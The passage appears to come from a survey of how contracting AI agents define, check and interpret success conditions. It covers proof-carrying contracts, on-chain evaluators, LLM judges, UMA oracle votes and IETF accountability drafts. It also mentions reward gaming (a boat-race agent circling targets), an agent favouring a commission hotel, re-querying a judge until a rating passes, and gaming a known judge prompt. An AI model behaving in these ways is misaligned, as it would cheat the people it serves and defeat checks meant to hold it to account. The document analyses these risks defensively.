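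A compliance check on the commitment alone would return "fulfilled" in all 2,181 cases. Similarly, a supplier that delivers a report for the quarter named in the condition has kept its promise, even if the customer needed a different quarter. Somebody made the mistake when turning the customer's need into a condition, and because the condition is exact, it binds the supplier to the wrong quarter.

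### Why no condition covers every case

More careful drafting would prevent some of these mistakes, but not all of them. Economists describe an ideal agreement, the complete contingent contract, that specifies what each party receives for every action in every possible situation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, collect the reasons why real contracts fall short of it. Several apply to the report:

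- People don't foresee everything. A cyberattack might delete the customer's sales data in February.
- Drafting takes time and money. For a $4,000 report, a week of legal work could cost more than the report.
- Enforcement is expensive. A clause about the quality of the analysis might require an expert witness in every dispute.
- Some facts are impossible to verify or describe without ambiguity, such as whether an analyst worked carefully.
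- One side may keep quiet on purpose. A supplier whose software often fails in March may not want to suggest a clause about failures.

Even a contract that looks complete can leave things out. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas, but the contract includes neither exception.

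Goals for AI systems have the same gaps. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing game by rewarding it for points. Its designers wanted it to finish the race, but it learned to circle a group of targets that earned points and never finished. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that such errors in specifying a goal are routine and largely unavoidable.

The report condition could fail in a similar way. It requires at least one chart, and a chart of orders per weekday would pass even if the customer wanted to know why sales had fallen. The customer could also require a chart of sales by product, but an agent under pressure to meet the condition with little effort could produce that chart just as thoughtlessly.

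An agent can behave like this without a hidden plan. In Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield's analysis, any difference between the goal an AI system has and the one a person intended creates a conflict of interest, because the system can do better by its own measure in ways that leave the person worse off. They discuss a system and its designer, who in principle share a goal. The supplier's agent and the customer don't start with a shared goal, because the agent works for the supplier.

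Parties may also leave a gap because they expect to know more later. They might plan to renegotiate, or to let a third party fill in the missing term if a dispute arises. For example, the two companies could write exact conditions for the deadline, the format and the orders covered, leave "sound analysis" undefined, and name an expert to judge it once the report is delivered.

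## Compliance checks: who decides whether the condition was met

Once the report has arrived, somebody still has to compare it with the success condition. A compliance check is the procedure for doing so. It takes evidence E and a condition P and returns a verdict:

check(E, P) = fulfilled, breached or undecided

Ideally, anyone who runs the check on the same evidence and condition gets the same verdict.

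### Three questions behind a verdict

A verdict depends on three separate questions:

- Is the evidence authentic? It must come from the source it names, and nobody may have altered it.
- Is it sufficient? It must contain enough to settle the condition either way. If it doesn't, the verdict is "undecided".
- Does it satisfy the condition? If so, the verdict is "fulfilled", and otherwise it is "breached".

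One line of the report condition requires the report to include at least 99% of the quarter's orders. Suppose the supplier's data file lists 19,850 orders. The supplier's signature shows that the file is authentic, but checking this line also requires the total number of orders, which the file doesn't show. If the customer's sales database holds 20,000 orders for the quarter, the share is 99.25% and the report passes this line.

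The customer owns the database, so its authenticity matters too. If the customer added 300 orders after seeing the report, the share would drop to 97.8% and the report would fail. The customer could prevent suspicion by sending the supplier a hash of the order list in January, before the work starts.

Two agents could get their verdict from a mathematical proof, an appointed evaluator, a language model with a fixed prompt, or a vote.

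### Proof: a contract for a family holiday

Most checks take place after the work is done. *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) proposes PC2, a system that checks every action before it runs. The agent can use its tools only through a program called the Airlock. With each tool call, the agent must supply a proof, in a formal language, that the call complies with the contract. The Airlock runs the call only if the proof is correct.

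In their main example, a family's agent hires a travel agency's agent to arrange a three-night trip and obtain a visa. The Airlock holds the family's passport and the agency's €300 fee from the start. The contract has three clauses that must hold at every moment, and a goal that releases the fee:

```
budget       total committed, including fees  <= 2000 euros
disclosure   passport goes only to the consulate
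rating       every booked hotel has a recorded rating >= 7 out of 10
goal         confirmed bookings for nights 1, 2 and 3, and visa = granted
```

If the consulate refuses the visa, or 30 days pass after signing, the Airlock refunds the fee to the family.

For each call, the Airlock itself writes the statement that the agent must prove. Let C be the clauses and s a state of the contract's records. Each tool comes with a model D, which lists every state that using the tool might lead to. Leaving aside changes while the Airlock checks the proof, the agent must prove that

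C(s′) is true for every s that fits what the agent can see, and every s′ that D allows from s.

To make a €900 booking, the agent has to show that the total stays within €2,000 whatever the hotel replies. The model must also allow at least one outcome for the call. Otherwise, a call the model doesn't cover would pass because there would be no outcomes to check. The agent doesn't have to prove its whole plan in advance, so it can spend €900 on the first night and look for cheaper rooms afterwards.

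Ciliberto and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that puts the agency's interests first:

| The agent's request | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Book Hotel Belvedere, which pays the agency a commission | Rejected | No rating of 7 or more on record |
| Have Hotel Belvedere rated, then rated again | 5 both times | The second request returns the recorded rating |
| Have Hotel Aurora rated, then book one night for €900 | Accepted | The rating is 8 and the total is within budget |
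| Send the passport to an address from an email | Rejected | The recipient isn't the consulate |
| Claim the fee while the visa is pending | Rejected | The agent can't prove the goal |
| Claim the fee once the bookings and visa are in place | €300 released | The goal holds |

The Airlock rejects the calls involving the commission and the fraudulent email because the statements the agent would have to prove are false, not because it detects either one. The agent has to find each proof, which can take a lot of work, but checking one takes little. Both parties can read a log of the accepted calls and their proofs.

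Ciliberto and colleagues prove that the clauses hold from the start of the contract until it closes, whatever calls and proofs the agent submits. They also prove that a contract can end in only three ways: it never starts, it settles from a state in which the goal holds, or the Airlock terminates it for an agreed reason such as the deadline. The agency can collect only if the agent proves that the goal holds, and once it has, the family can't veto the payment.

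These results concern the contract's records. To extend them to the family's actual money, passport and trip, Ciliberto and colleagues need further assumptions. None requires the agent to be honest, provided that it can act only through the Airlock, but together the results depend on the following:

- The proof checker never accepts a false statement, and the Airlock runs as designed, including the routine that starts and ends the contract.
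- Each tool's model covers everything that can happen. If a hotel can add a charge that the model leaves out, a correct proof could still allow overspending.
- The records stay true to the world. If a payment service reports €900 and charges €950, the proofs will be about the wrong amount.
- The clauses and the goal, as written, are enough to give the parties the protection and the result they want.

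The records are probably the hardest to guarantee, because they depend on hotels, banks and consulates that neither party controls. The meaning of each record also matters, because "The hotel confirmed the booking on 3 May" remains true after the hotel cancels. If the goal requires only a past confirmation, the agency could collect its fee even though the family has no room.

The six-line report condition could serve as a goal in PC2, and the supplier would receive its $4,000 as soon as it proved all six lines. PC2 would also help with a promise never to pass the customer's data to anyone else. The supplier can't prove it kept that promise with its own log, which may be incomplete, but under PC2 the agent can send data only through the Airlock.

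In both contracts, missing proof counts against the agent. A supplier that delivers a perfect report but can't prove it before the contract expires gets nothing. Writing the contract and the tool models also takes skilled work, though Ciliberto and colleagues expect companies to reuse them for common tasks such as payments. The researchers have formalised the system in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and published the code. The travel session is only an illustration, and the system so far covers one agent under one contract.

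### An appointed evaluator: ERC-8183

If the parties haven't formally defined what makes an analysis "sound", nobody can write a formal proof that it is, but they can appoint someone to decide. *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for doing this on Ethereum, a blockchain that runs smart contracts. The client creates a job, naming an evaluator as it does so, and deposits the payment. The provider does the work and submits a reference to it, such as a hash. The evaluator then decides whether the provider gets paid.

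A job is always in one of six states:

| State | What it means | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Nobody has deposited money | The client funds or rejects the job |
| Funded | The payment is in escrow | The provider submits work, or the evaluator rejects the job |
| Submitted | The provider has submitted its work | Only the evaluator can complete or reject the job |
| Completed | The provider has received the payment | Nothing |
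| Rejected | The client has its money back, if it had paid | Nothing |
| Expired | Time ran out and the client has its money back | Nothing |

Once the job's expiry time has passed, anyone can trigger a refund from "funded" or "submitted".

In A2A, the agent that does the work reports it as completed. Under ERC-8183, the provider can't mark its own work as completed, and once the job is funded, the client can't withdraw its money before expiry. But the standard has no field for a success condition, and the job's description is plain text. The evaluator can give a reason for its decision, usually as a hash of evidence stored elsewhere, but doesn't have to. The public record might therefore show that the evaluator rejected the work without showing which requirement it failed.

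Whether the supplier is paid then depends on the evaluator. Crapis and colleagues warn that a malicious evaluator can complete or reject a job arbitrarily, and that the standard provides no way to dispute the result. The client may also appoint itself as evaluator. A customer that did so could download the report, reject it and take back its $4,000. The supplier can see who the evaluator is before it starts work, so it could refuse the job. It could also still go to court if its work were unfairly rejected.

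An evaluator that never responds has the same effect as one that rejects the work. Suppose the report arrives on 14 March, the job expires on 16 March, and the evaluator is on holiday. Anyone can then trigger a refund on the 16th, even though the supplier delivered on time. A job has only one expiry time, which covers both the work and its evaluation, so a careful supplier would insist on an expiry date well after the delivery deadline.

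In the sample code that accompanies ERC-8183, the operator can set a fee for evaluators as a percentage of the payment, but evaluators receive it only when they approve the work. An evaluator that depends on these fees has a reason to approve bad reports.

The sample code also differs from the text. The text lets either the client or the provider set the price, and requires the client to confirm the expected price when it pays, so that nobody can change the price at the last moment. In the main sample contract, only the provider can set the price, and the confirmation is missing. A developer who followed the code would build something that doesn't meet the standard, though such errors are common in drafts.

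In the forum discussion of *ERC-8183*, one participant proposes that evaluators deposit a stake, which they lose if they repeatedly judge badly. The system would assign evaluators partly at random, so that a client couldn't choose its own. The participant notes that this works only if an evaluator would lose more than it could gain from corruption. Someone would also have to decide which verdicts were bad.

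The evaluator can be a smart contract that runs a fixed test, such as checking a cryptographic proof. This removes the evaluator's discretion, but only for conditions a program can evaluate.

### A fixed model and prompt

Hotel quality is the one term in the travel contract that no formula can judge. The parties therefore appoint what Ciliberto and colleagues call an expert, a procedure fixed at signing whose answer counts as the truth. The expert here is a specific model with a specific prompt, which rates hotels from photos and reviews. The agent's proof shows only that a rating of at least 7 is on record, not that the rating is accurate.

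The Airlock records each rating and returns it whenever the agent asks about the same hotel with the same evidence. Without this rule, an agent could keep asking until it got a high enough rating. If a model gives a mediocre hotel a 7 in 30% of attempts, an agent with five attempts has an 83% chance of getting at least one 7 (1 − 0.7⁵). But the rule also makes an unlucky first rating permanent, and the agent might still get another attempt with new photos.

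Parties that rely on such a judge need to know how often it agrees with people and with itself. Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) measured both in *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, using 259 questions from Polymarket, a site where people bet on real events. Traders had disputed the outcome of each question, and UMA, a system that settles disputes by vote, had since produced a final answer. Each of five models with web access answered every question three times, and the majority answer counted.

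| Model | Agreed with the final answer | Same answer in all three runs |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.58% | 87.64% |
| Qwen Max | 89.19% | 96.14% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.03% | 95.75% |
| GPT-4o | 78.38% | 64.09% |
| GPT-4o Search Preview | 71.43% | 86.10% |

A model can judge consistently and still be wrong. GPT-4o Search Preview gave the same answer three times on 223 questions but agreed with UMA on only 185, so it consistently disagreed with UMA on at least 38. Qwen Max did so on at least 18. Taking the majority of a model's repeated answers doesn't correct such errors.

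Agreement of nearly 90% on disputed questions is impressive, since easy questions rarely lead to disputes. But UMA's answers may be wrong, and although the prompt told the models to use only information from before the decision, some may have found or remembered later coverage. Wen and colleagues also don't report how many questions ended in "no", so it is unclear how well a judge would do by always giving the most common answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, however, and newer ones may do better.

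The biggest difference from a contract is that nobody was trying to fool the models. A supplier that knows the customer's judging model and prompt could use them to test drafts until one passes, then submit that one. A model may also make more errors in one direction than the other. In Tang and colleagues' study of empty promises, the model checker tended to classify replies as empty promises that people considered honest refusals or questions.

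A model that could warn the parties about an ambiguous condition before they signed would be useful. Wen and colleagues tested something close to this by giving four models the rules of 1,098 questions, half of which had led to disputes, and asking which ones would. The best model, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, was right 57% of the time and GPT-4o only 40%, where guessing would be right half the time. Wen and colleagues conclude that disputes come mainly from events, such as conflicting reports, and not from unclear rules. But the rules may also have been unclear in ways the models didn't notice.

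### A challenge period and a vote: UMA

A cheaper approach is to accept whatever answer someone proposes unless another person objects. UMA runs what it calls an optimistic oracle, a service that gives blockchain programs answers about the outside world. It works as follows:

1. Someone posts a question with instructions for answering it, a reward, a bond and a challenge period.
2. A proposer gives an answer and deposits the bond.
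3. If nobody objects during the challenge period, the answer stands, and the proposer gets back the bond and earns the reward.
4. Anyone who disagrees can deposit a bond of their own and dispute the answer, which sends the question to a vote.
5. Holders of UMA's token who have staked their tokens vote in secret for 24 hours and reveal their votes over the next 24. An answer needs at least 65% of the staked tokens cast for it.
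6. Voters in the minority, and stakers who didn't vote, lose part of their stake to the majority. The losing side of the dispute also forfeits its bond.

*Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) gives a challenge period of two hours to two days, and two to four days for a vote. On Polymarket, a proposer posts a $750 bond to earn $2, according to Polymarket Guide's *UMA Oracle*. If the proposer loses the bond on every wrong answer, it must be right at least 99.7% of the time to break even.

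Most answers go unchallenged. UMA reports that 99.8% of requests settle without a vote. Nechepurenko (2026), in *Resolution Is Not Settlement, Part I*, counted 1,604 disputes among 159,447 proposals on Polymarket, or about 1%. The figures differ partly because a first dispute on Polymarket can restart the question without a vote. A low dispute rate doesn't prove that the answers are right, since an error can go uncorrected if nobody finds it worthwhile to post a bond to dispute it.

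### Did Zelenskyy wear a suit?

In 2025, Polymarket offered a bet on whether Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, would wear a suit before July. The rule, which Accrue's *Will Zelenskyy wear a suit before July?* reproduces, required an authentic photograph or video of him "wearing a suit" between 22 May and 30 June. The answer was to come from "a consensus of credible reporting". He then attended a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers.

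The Defiant's *Polymarket Controversy Heats Up After the Zelenskyy Suit Market Resolves* puts trading at $242 million, while Struct, another site that tracks these markets, counts $275 million. More than 57% of the volume came in the last six days, after the question should have been settled. The first answer, on 1 July, was "yes", but someone disputed it. Polymarket Guide's *Market Resolution and Response* records that in the 4 July dispute, 93.25% of the vote went to "no suit" and 5.44% to "yes", and that the market closed as "no" on 8 July.

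The dispute was about whether his clothes satisfied the condition, not whether the photographs were authentic or showed enough of the outfit. Those who favoured "no" pointed out that he had no tie and that the jacket and trousers didn't match in the usual way. UMA had also ruled in May that a similar outfit wasn't a suit. Calvin Hamilton, a member of UMA's community, said on Discord that the test was what the media believed, and that the media overwhelmingly called it a suit (quoted in DL News). A menswear expert thought the outfit met the technical definition of a suit but that most people wouldn't see it as one.

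The rule didn't define "suit". It also didn't specify which outlets were credible or how many made a consensus, so a voter could defend either answer.

UMA's incentives encouraged voters to agree with each other, but not necessarily on the truth. A voter loses money by voting against the majority, so the safest vote is for whatever the others will choose. Usually that is the true answer, since it is also the obvious one. The Defiant's *Zelenskyy's Fashion Tests Polymarket* argues that once "no" looked likely to win, it was rational to vote "no" regardless of what Zelenskyy wore. Votes are secret while voting is open, but the ruling in May gave everyone a good idea of the likely result.

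Some traders claimed that large token holders had manipulated the result. The Defiant found no proof, and UMA's co-founder Hart Lambur denied it. But the general concern is reasonable. *SoK* (2025), a survey of decentralised prediction markets, found that five wallets held 45.6% of UMA's votes and that 13 held more than 65%, enough to decide any question. UMA's tokens were worth about $95 million in total, much less than the volume of this one market, although volume counts every trade and so overstates what an attacker could win. UMA also makes stakers wait a week to withdraw their tokens, and expects a corrupt vote to destroy the tokens' value in that time.

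"Suit" is not the only word to have caused such a dispute. Bloomberg Law's *Polymarket Is Struggling With a $59 Million Bet About Itself* (December 2025) reported a dispute over whether Polymarket's own US platform had gone "live" when the company opened it to a small group of testers. Two companies could argue in the same way over whether a supplier has "delivered" a report that it shared with one person at the customer for comments.

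Polymarket can clarify its rules after a question opens. Nechepurenko found 1,549 official clarifications, most of which came after the question had been sent to the oracle but before anyone proposed an answer. Clarifying the rules at that stage is better than leaving the ambiguity to voters, but in a contract it would mean that one party learned part of the standard after starting work.

UMA has since developed a managed version of its oracle for Polymarket. According to the security firm OpenZeppelin, this version can restrict who may propose answers and who may settle a question. That makes it more like a system of appointed evaluators.

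### The four checks on the quarterly report

Suppose the two companies kept the loose JACS record, with its two conflicting deadlines, and the report arrived after the first deadline but before the second. To use a proof, they would have had to choose one deadline before signing, because the formal contract needs a single value. An evaluator could choose one afterwards. A language model would also choose one, though it might choose differently in each run, and voters would choose whichever deadline they expected other voters to choose.

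With the exact six-line condition, a program can give the verdict, and the other methods only add cost and error. "Sound analysis" still needs judgement:

| Check | Judging "sound analysis" | Main cost | Likely failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proof | Only through an appointed expert | Writing the contract and tool models | The records or clauses don't match the world |
| Appointed evaluator | Yes, if the evaluator is competent | The evaluator's fee | Bias, or no response before the job expires |
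| Fixed model and prompt | Yes, with errors | Testing the model beforehand | The supplier tailors the report to the model |
| Challenge period and vote | Yes, but voters may follow one another | Bonds, and days of delay if someone objects | Voters with too little knowledge or too much power |

A public vote would also require showing voters the report and probably the customer's sales data, which few companies would publish to settle a $4,000 dispute. Voters would find an analysis of an unfamiliar company's sales harder to judge than a photograph of a president.

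The two companies would probably do best to combine methods. A program could check the six lines, and an independent analyst could judge the analysis. Both companies would choose the analyst, who would earn the same fee for either verdict. They could allow each side a few days to object and name a second analyst to settle any objection. They would also have to agree on what happens if the analyst never replies. ERC-8183 would refund the customer by default, even if the supplier had done the work.

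## Giving the fields of a schema one meaning for every party

The two companies will reach the same verdict on the six-line condition for the quarterly report only if they agree on what each field means. One line requires the report to have "arrived" before 00:01 UTC on 16 March, and the companies agreed to take the time from the customer's upload server. But a server can log both the start and the end of an upload. If a large file starts uploading at 23:58 and finishes at 00:03, it is on time by the first entry and late by the second.

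### Why a valid record can have two meanings

Software can check that "deadline" holds a date and time and that "authorised" is true or false, but these checks don't determine which facts would make either value correct.

Let M(f, v) be the set of situations that satisfy value v in field f. The supplier has its own version of this rule, M_S, and the customer has M_C. The field has one meaning for both if

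M_S(f, v) = M_C(f, v) for every value v that the schema allows.

A schema check looks only at v, so a record can pass whether or not the two sets are equal. The two companies might differ like this:

| Field | Supplier's meaning | Customer's meaning | Case in which they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | Last moment to send the report | Last moment to receive it | The supplier sends it at 23:50 and it arrives at 00:20 |
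| Authorised | The order is within the agent's spending limit | A manager approved this order | The order is within the limit, but no manager saw it |
| Delivery | The file is on the customer's server | The customer's staff can open the file | The file is on the server, but nobody has the password |

Such differences can stay hidden for a long time. A report that arrives a week early satisfies both meanings of "deadline", so the companies could complete dozens of orders before one exposed the difference. A good trading record is therefore weak evidence that two companies mean the same thing by a field.

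### The Australian report on semantic divergence

*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) examines this problem as part of a wider study that Gradient Institute, a research organisation, prepared for the Australian government. It divides deployments into three tiers. In the first, one organisation governs every agent. In the second, several organisations deploy agents under a shared agreement. In the third, agents meet on the open internet with no central authority.

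Semantic divergence becomes a prominent risk in the second tier. It can arise whenever agents from different organisations exchange information without a common vocabulary, whether in plain language or through a schema. Reid and colleagues give "deadline" and "authorised" as examples of fields that can mean different things in practice to each side. They call the result a silent failure, because each agent acts on its own interpretation and nothing signals an error. They also note that OWASP, a software security organisation, lists this divergence as something a hostile agent could exploit.

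Their remedies fall into two groups. The first belongs in the agreement between the organisations:

- It should define important terms, such as "delivery", "place order" and "authorise payment".
- It should require the organisations to test their agents together.
- It should specify whose reading is authoritative in a dispute. Otherwise, each company can claim that its own agent acted correctly, and neither claim defeats the other.

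The second group belongs in the shared infrastructure, which can reject any message that doesn't fit a common schema. Reid and colleagues acknowledge that the main limitation of this control is that parties can mean different things by the same field. A platform could reject a deadline of "soon", but it would accept valid times from two companies that apply the deadline to different events.

This analysis is conceptual and gives no estimate of how often such misunderstandings occur. Its most useful remedy is a shared vocabulary, but two agents meeting on the open internet may not have agreed on one.

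### A common ontology

Companies can give fields the same meaning by adopting the same ontology. It might define a "delivery" as having one file, one recipient and one completion time, and define the completion time as the moment the recipient's server has stored the whole file. Agents could then refer to this definition by its identifier instead of writing their own.

In FIPA-ACL, the early agent language, a message could include an "ontology" parameter, which named the ontology that defined the symbols in the message. The receiving agent could check whether it recognised the name, but not whether the sender's software applied the definitions in the same way. The parameter was optional, so agents could leave it out when their designers assumed that everyone understood the terms. Somebody also had to write the ontologies for each trade and keep them up to date.

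Definitions also rely on words that may need defining. If "delivery" requires the server to have stored the file, the companies might still disagree about a file that a virus scanner has quarantined. A good ontology reduces the problem to terms that people rarely dispute, but each extra level of detail takes more work to write and implement.

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, propose something smaller in a draft posted at the IETF. Under their rule, any value that the parties compare must declare its basis:

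| Kind of value | What it must declare |
|---|---|
| Quantity | The unit, from a named and versioned list |
| Money | Currency, gross or net, any tax basis, and rounding |
| Time | Which event it marks, the source of the time, and the time scale and offset |
| Ratio | What the top and bottom numbers count |
| Code | The code list and its version |

If the basis is missing, software must report the value as not comparable. It must not guess the basis from the field's name or convert the value on its own. The report condition would have to specify whether "arrived" refers to the start or end of the upload, and whether "share of Q1 orders included" counts cancelled orders. Software would also have to report the AP2 budget of 1000.00 as not comparable, because it had no unit and appeared beside payments in cents.

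In one example in the draft, a record contains text that begins "eur:250:acme-corp". Separate fields define the amount and currency, so Mih and colleagues forbid software to infer an amount from this text, even though most readers would take it for a payment of €250 to Acme. They consider silent conversion between units or bases the error most likely to pass every cryptographic check.

A declared basis works best for numbers, times and codes. It doesn't help much with terms like "sound analysis". A company can also declare one basis while its software uses another.

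### Mappings between vocabularies

Companies that already have their own vocabularies may prefer to translate between them. Translating directly between every pair of ten formats requires 45 two-way mappings, or n(n − 1)/2 for n formats, but ten mappings are enough if each format maps to one shared vocabulary.

Mih (2026), in *Agent Accountability*, a companion draft with the same main title, sets rules for mappings of the shared kind. Each mapping must be an explicit, finite list of pairs with a version number and its own test cases. Software may not add a pair because two words look similar. In an invented example, a permission format has three possible verdicts:

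| Verdict in the format | Meaning in the shared vocabulary |
|---|---|
| granted | authorized |
| rejected | denied |
| granted_with_conditions | conditional |

If a record arrives with the verdict "approved", the software must not count it as permission. The word could mean that a manager had approved the budget but not this particular purchase, even though any English speaker would guess that it means "granted".

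A mapping still depends on the judgement of whoever writes it. "Completed" implies success in A2A but not in WS-Agreement, so a mapping that paired the two would record failed calculations as successful, and software would repeat the error consistently. A correct mapping would need more information from WS-Agreement, such as whether the provider fulfilled its guarantee.

Translation can also change how much one party has agreed to. Mih distinguishes an acknowledgement, in which one company confirms that it received or observed the other's record, from a mutual attestation, in which both companies sign statements about the same action and become bound to a joint account. The customer can acknowledge the supplier's delivery record without accepting that the report is adequate. A mapping that treated both as "confirmed" would lose that difference, so the draft doesn't allow software to substitute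 one for the other.

### Negotiating meaning before the work starts

Agents could also agree on the meaning of their terms for each transaction. In a proposal for a layered "Internet of Agents", one layer would standardise the form of messages, including types such as "request" and "inform". In a second layer, the agents would negotiate a shared context and fix it before they begin. This context would be a formal schema of the concepts, tasks and parameters they need.

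For the quarterly report, the supplier's agent might propose that "delivery" means the server has stored the whole file. The customer's agent might add that the file must pass a virus scan. Once they agreed, both could sign a hash of the definition and refer to it in later messages. They would only have to define the terms used in this order, which is much less work than writing an ontology for the whole industry.

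The agents need some shared language to negotiate in, and they can negotiate only about ambiguities they notice. If the supplier's agent assumes "Q1" means January to March and the customer's agent assumes it means October to December, neither has a reason to ask.

Negotiation can also create a security risk. Reid and colleagues warn that, during a conversation, a counterparty can supply links or protocols that take an agent outside the environment its company approved. They recommend treating such references as content, not as instructions. The customer's agent would need to apply the same caution to a definition it downloads from the supplier.

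An agent that agrees to a new definition of "delivery" may change what its company owes or when the company has to pay. Reid and colleagues recommend explicit human approval before an agent makes irreversible or high-value commitments, and changes to important definitions would often warrant approval too.

### Shared test cases

Instead of trying to write a perfect definition, two companies can agree on the verdict in particular cases. With all times in UTC, the cases for the quarterly report might include these:

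| Case | Agreed verdict |
|---|---|
| The upload ends at noon on 15 March | Fulfilled |
| The upload ends at 00:00:40 on 16 March | Fulfilled, because of the 60-second tolerance |
| The upload starts at 23:58 on 15 March and ends at 00:03 | Breached |
| The report covers orders from January to March | Breached |
| The server is down at the deadline | Undecided |

The first two cases assume that the report meets the condition's other lines. Each company runs its own software on the cases before signing. If the supplier's program returns "fulfilled" for the third case, the companies have found that they mean different things by "arrived", even though neither had thought to define it.

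Test cases can't prove that two programs always agree, because the programs may differ on a case nobody included. Test cases are most useful near the boundaries of a definition, where people have to imagine awkward situations in advance.

### The IETF drafts on agent accountability

A group of IETF drafts makes the most detailed attempt to build shared tests for agents' records. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) describes the overall system, in which the user, the agents and any outside services each record their own part of a transaction. Shared identifiers link the records so that an auditor can reconstruct what happened.

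In one of their examples, a user asks an agent for a cheap flight. The agent contacts a booking agency's agent, which contacts an airline's agent, and the user ends up with a non-cancellable business-class ticket. Without linked records, the user can't tell which of the three agents was at fault. Such records might let an auditor find the first message that omitted "cheap". But if every message included the word, the auditor would still need to know what each agent took it to mean.

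Mih and colleagues divide the records into four "slots", each of which answers a separate question:

| Slot | Question | In the report example |
|---|---|---|
| CAN (permission) | Was the agent permitted to act? | Did the mandate cover a $4,000 purchase? |
| WHO (authoriser) | Which accountable person authorised this exact action? | Did the manager approve this order before the agent placed it? |
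| WHAT (conduct) | What did the agent do? | What did the agent send, and did it receive a response? |
| AUDIT (enforcement) | Did the system apply its rules correctly? | Did the spending check run before the order went out? |

This makes "authorised" less ambiguous, because a valid spending limit goes in the first slot and a manager's approval in the second. For the second slot, software must still report separately whether the signature is valid and whether the other company trusts the signer.

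The conduct slot similarly fixes the meaning of "delivered". If the supplier's agent sends the report but receives no response, it must record the action as dispatched and unconfirmed. It may record a confirmed effect only if it holds a hash of the response. But none of the four slots establishes whether the report met its success condition, so an authorised agent could send the wrong quarter's figures and still have a perfect set of records.

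#### What a verifier can derive

Mih draws a boundary between what software can work out from the records and what people have to define. The verifying program receives four inputs:

- the records themselves
- a manifest, which lists the required records and the rule for combining their results
- the definitions of any rules that compare one record with another
- fixed versions of the vocabularies and mappings

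Two conforming programs must produce the same results from the same inputs. From these inputs, they can determine whether a reference points to the right record and whether the overall result follows from the separate results.

They can't derive which conclusions a slot permits, whether "granted" means "authorized", or what makes two records concern the same agent. In the draft's worked example, a permission record and a conduct record both contain the name "agent-7", and a stated rule treats matching names as the same agent. If the customer's record used the name "procurement-bot" instead, the program would need another rule. The program isn't allowed to use a language model to decide during the check, although a record can include a model's earlier output.

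The two companies might also have different manifests. The supplier's might require only proof of delivery, while the customer's also requires a named manager's approval. Before the check begins, the parties must identify which manifest applies. The signed result must contain hashes of the manifest and vocabularies used, so that companies with conflicting results can first find out whether they applied the same rules.

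#### Two implementations that mostly disagreed

Mih reports a run in which two independently written implementations agreed on fewer than half of their shared test cases. Mih attributes every disagreement to a declared rule and traces what remained to a precondition that neither side had stated.

The precondition concerned how the programs computed hashes. The full method and the simpler one both put a record into a standard form and hashed it with the same function. But only the full method also left out certain fields, treated missing fields in a fixed way, and refused numbers that different software may represent differently. The two hashes were therefore guaranteed to match only for records with no excluded fields, missing fields, or numbers of this kind.

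Large whole numbers show why the last rule matters. A common number format can't store every whole number above about nine quadrillion (2⁵³) exactly, so it can turn 9,007,199,254,740,993 into 9,007,199,254,740,992. Two programs could then read the same record and hash different numbers without either reporting an error.

This disagreement was about bytes, not the meaning of "delivery", and Mih, who designed the method, gives no counts. Still, two teams overlooked an assumption in hashing, one of the most exactly specified operations in computing, so companies that define business terms are likely to overlook more.

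The draft therefore requires a test set to include both valid records and defective ones that a program must refuse. For each type of defect, the set must also include the same record with the defect removed. The program must accept this corrected record, which shows that it refused the original because of the defect. A test also fails if two programs give the same answer when a rule should have made them differ, because one of them may not be applying the rule.

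The first test pack for the four slots has 27 cases: one valid set of records, 13 defective sets, and 13 corrected versions. Two of the defective sets concern meaning directly. One has a compared field with no declared basis, and the other has two fields with incompatible bases and no mapping between them. The correct answer to both is "indeterminate". A program that passes can detect when it lacks the information to compare two values, but it can't supply the missing definition.

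#### Status of the drafts

All three are individual drafts that no IETF working group has adopted. The test pack is only a candidate because nobody outside the team that built it has yet reproduced its results. It also tests the July version of the slots draft, not the August revision. Mih leaves the manifest format, the registry structure and the method for generating tests to later versions.

In May 2026, Kuehlewind proposed a working group on AI agent auditing in *New draft on AI Agent Auditing and proposed BoF/WG charter*. In July, an IETF session considered a group for agent communication more generally. According to the IETF's *Minutes — Agent Communication Protocols (agentproto) BoF*, participants strongly agreed that the problem was worth solving and supported forming a group, but they didn't support the scope as written.

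### Whether language models already share enough meaning

The main agent protocols leave much of the meaning to plain language. In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools, a tool's definition can specify the fields and types of its inputs, but the description of what the tool does is ordinary text. A2A carries text, files and structured data between agents, as did ACP, an IBM protocol that has since merged into A2A. All three can indicate that a message contains a date or a PDF, but none has a standard rule for when a report counts as delivered.

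That may matter less than it would have for older software. A program from the FIPA period needed an explicit rule to connect "due date" with "deadline", while a language model can usually make the connection by itself. In the Minecraft experiments by Zhu, Yuan and colleagues, a DeepSeek model used a written description to choose between two assignments and was almost always right. Reid and colleagues also expect companies to use many of the same commercial models, which could make their agents' interpretations more alike. But a company can't choose the other side's model, and it can't see which one is used unless their agreement requires disclosure.

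Even two copies of the same model could interpret a field differently if they have instructions from different companies. Reid and colleagues note that small changes in wording can affect a model's output, and that an agent doesn't know its company's standards of conduct unless someone provides them.

The experiments by Wei and colleagues on cancelled promises come close to testing what "authorised" means. The six models differed widely over whose word could cancel a promise. All six did better with a written policy, so an explicit rule added something that their general command of English hadn't, though even the best model still made mistakes with it.

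A model can misread even a detailed specification, as one did with Zhu and Chang's. Companies also can't rely on a model to identify which terms will cause trouble, since even the best model in Wen and colleagues' study did only slightly better than guessing.

None of these experiments had agents from two companies interpret the same contract field, so they are indirect evidence. Some of the models were also small or are now old, and newer ones may do better.

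But better models can't recover a fact the record leaves out. If the record doesn't specify when the customer's financial year begins, no reader can tell from the text alone which quarter "Q1" means. A capable agent might notice the ambiguity and ask, which would solve the problem if it asked before the companies signed.

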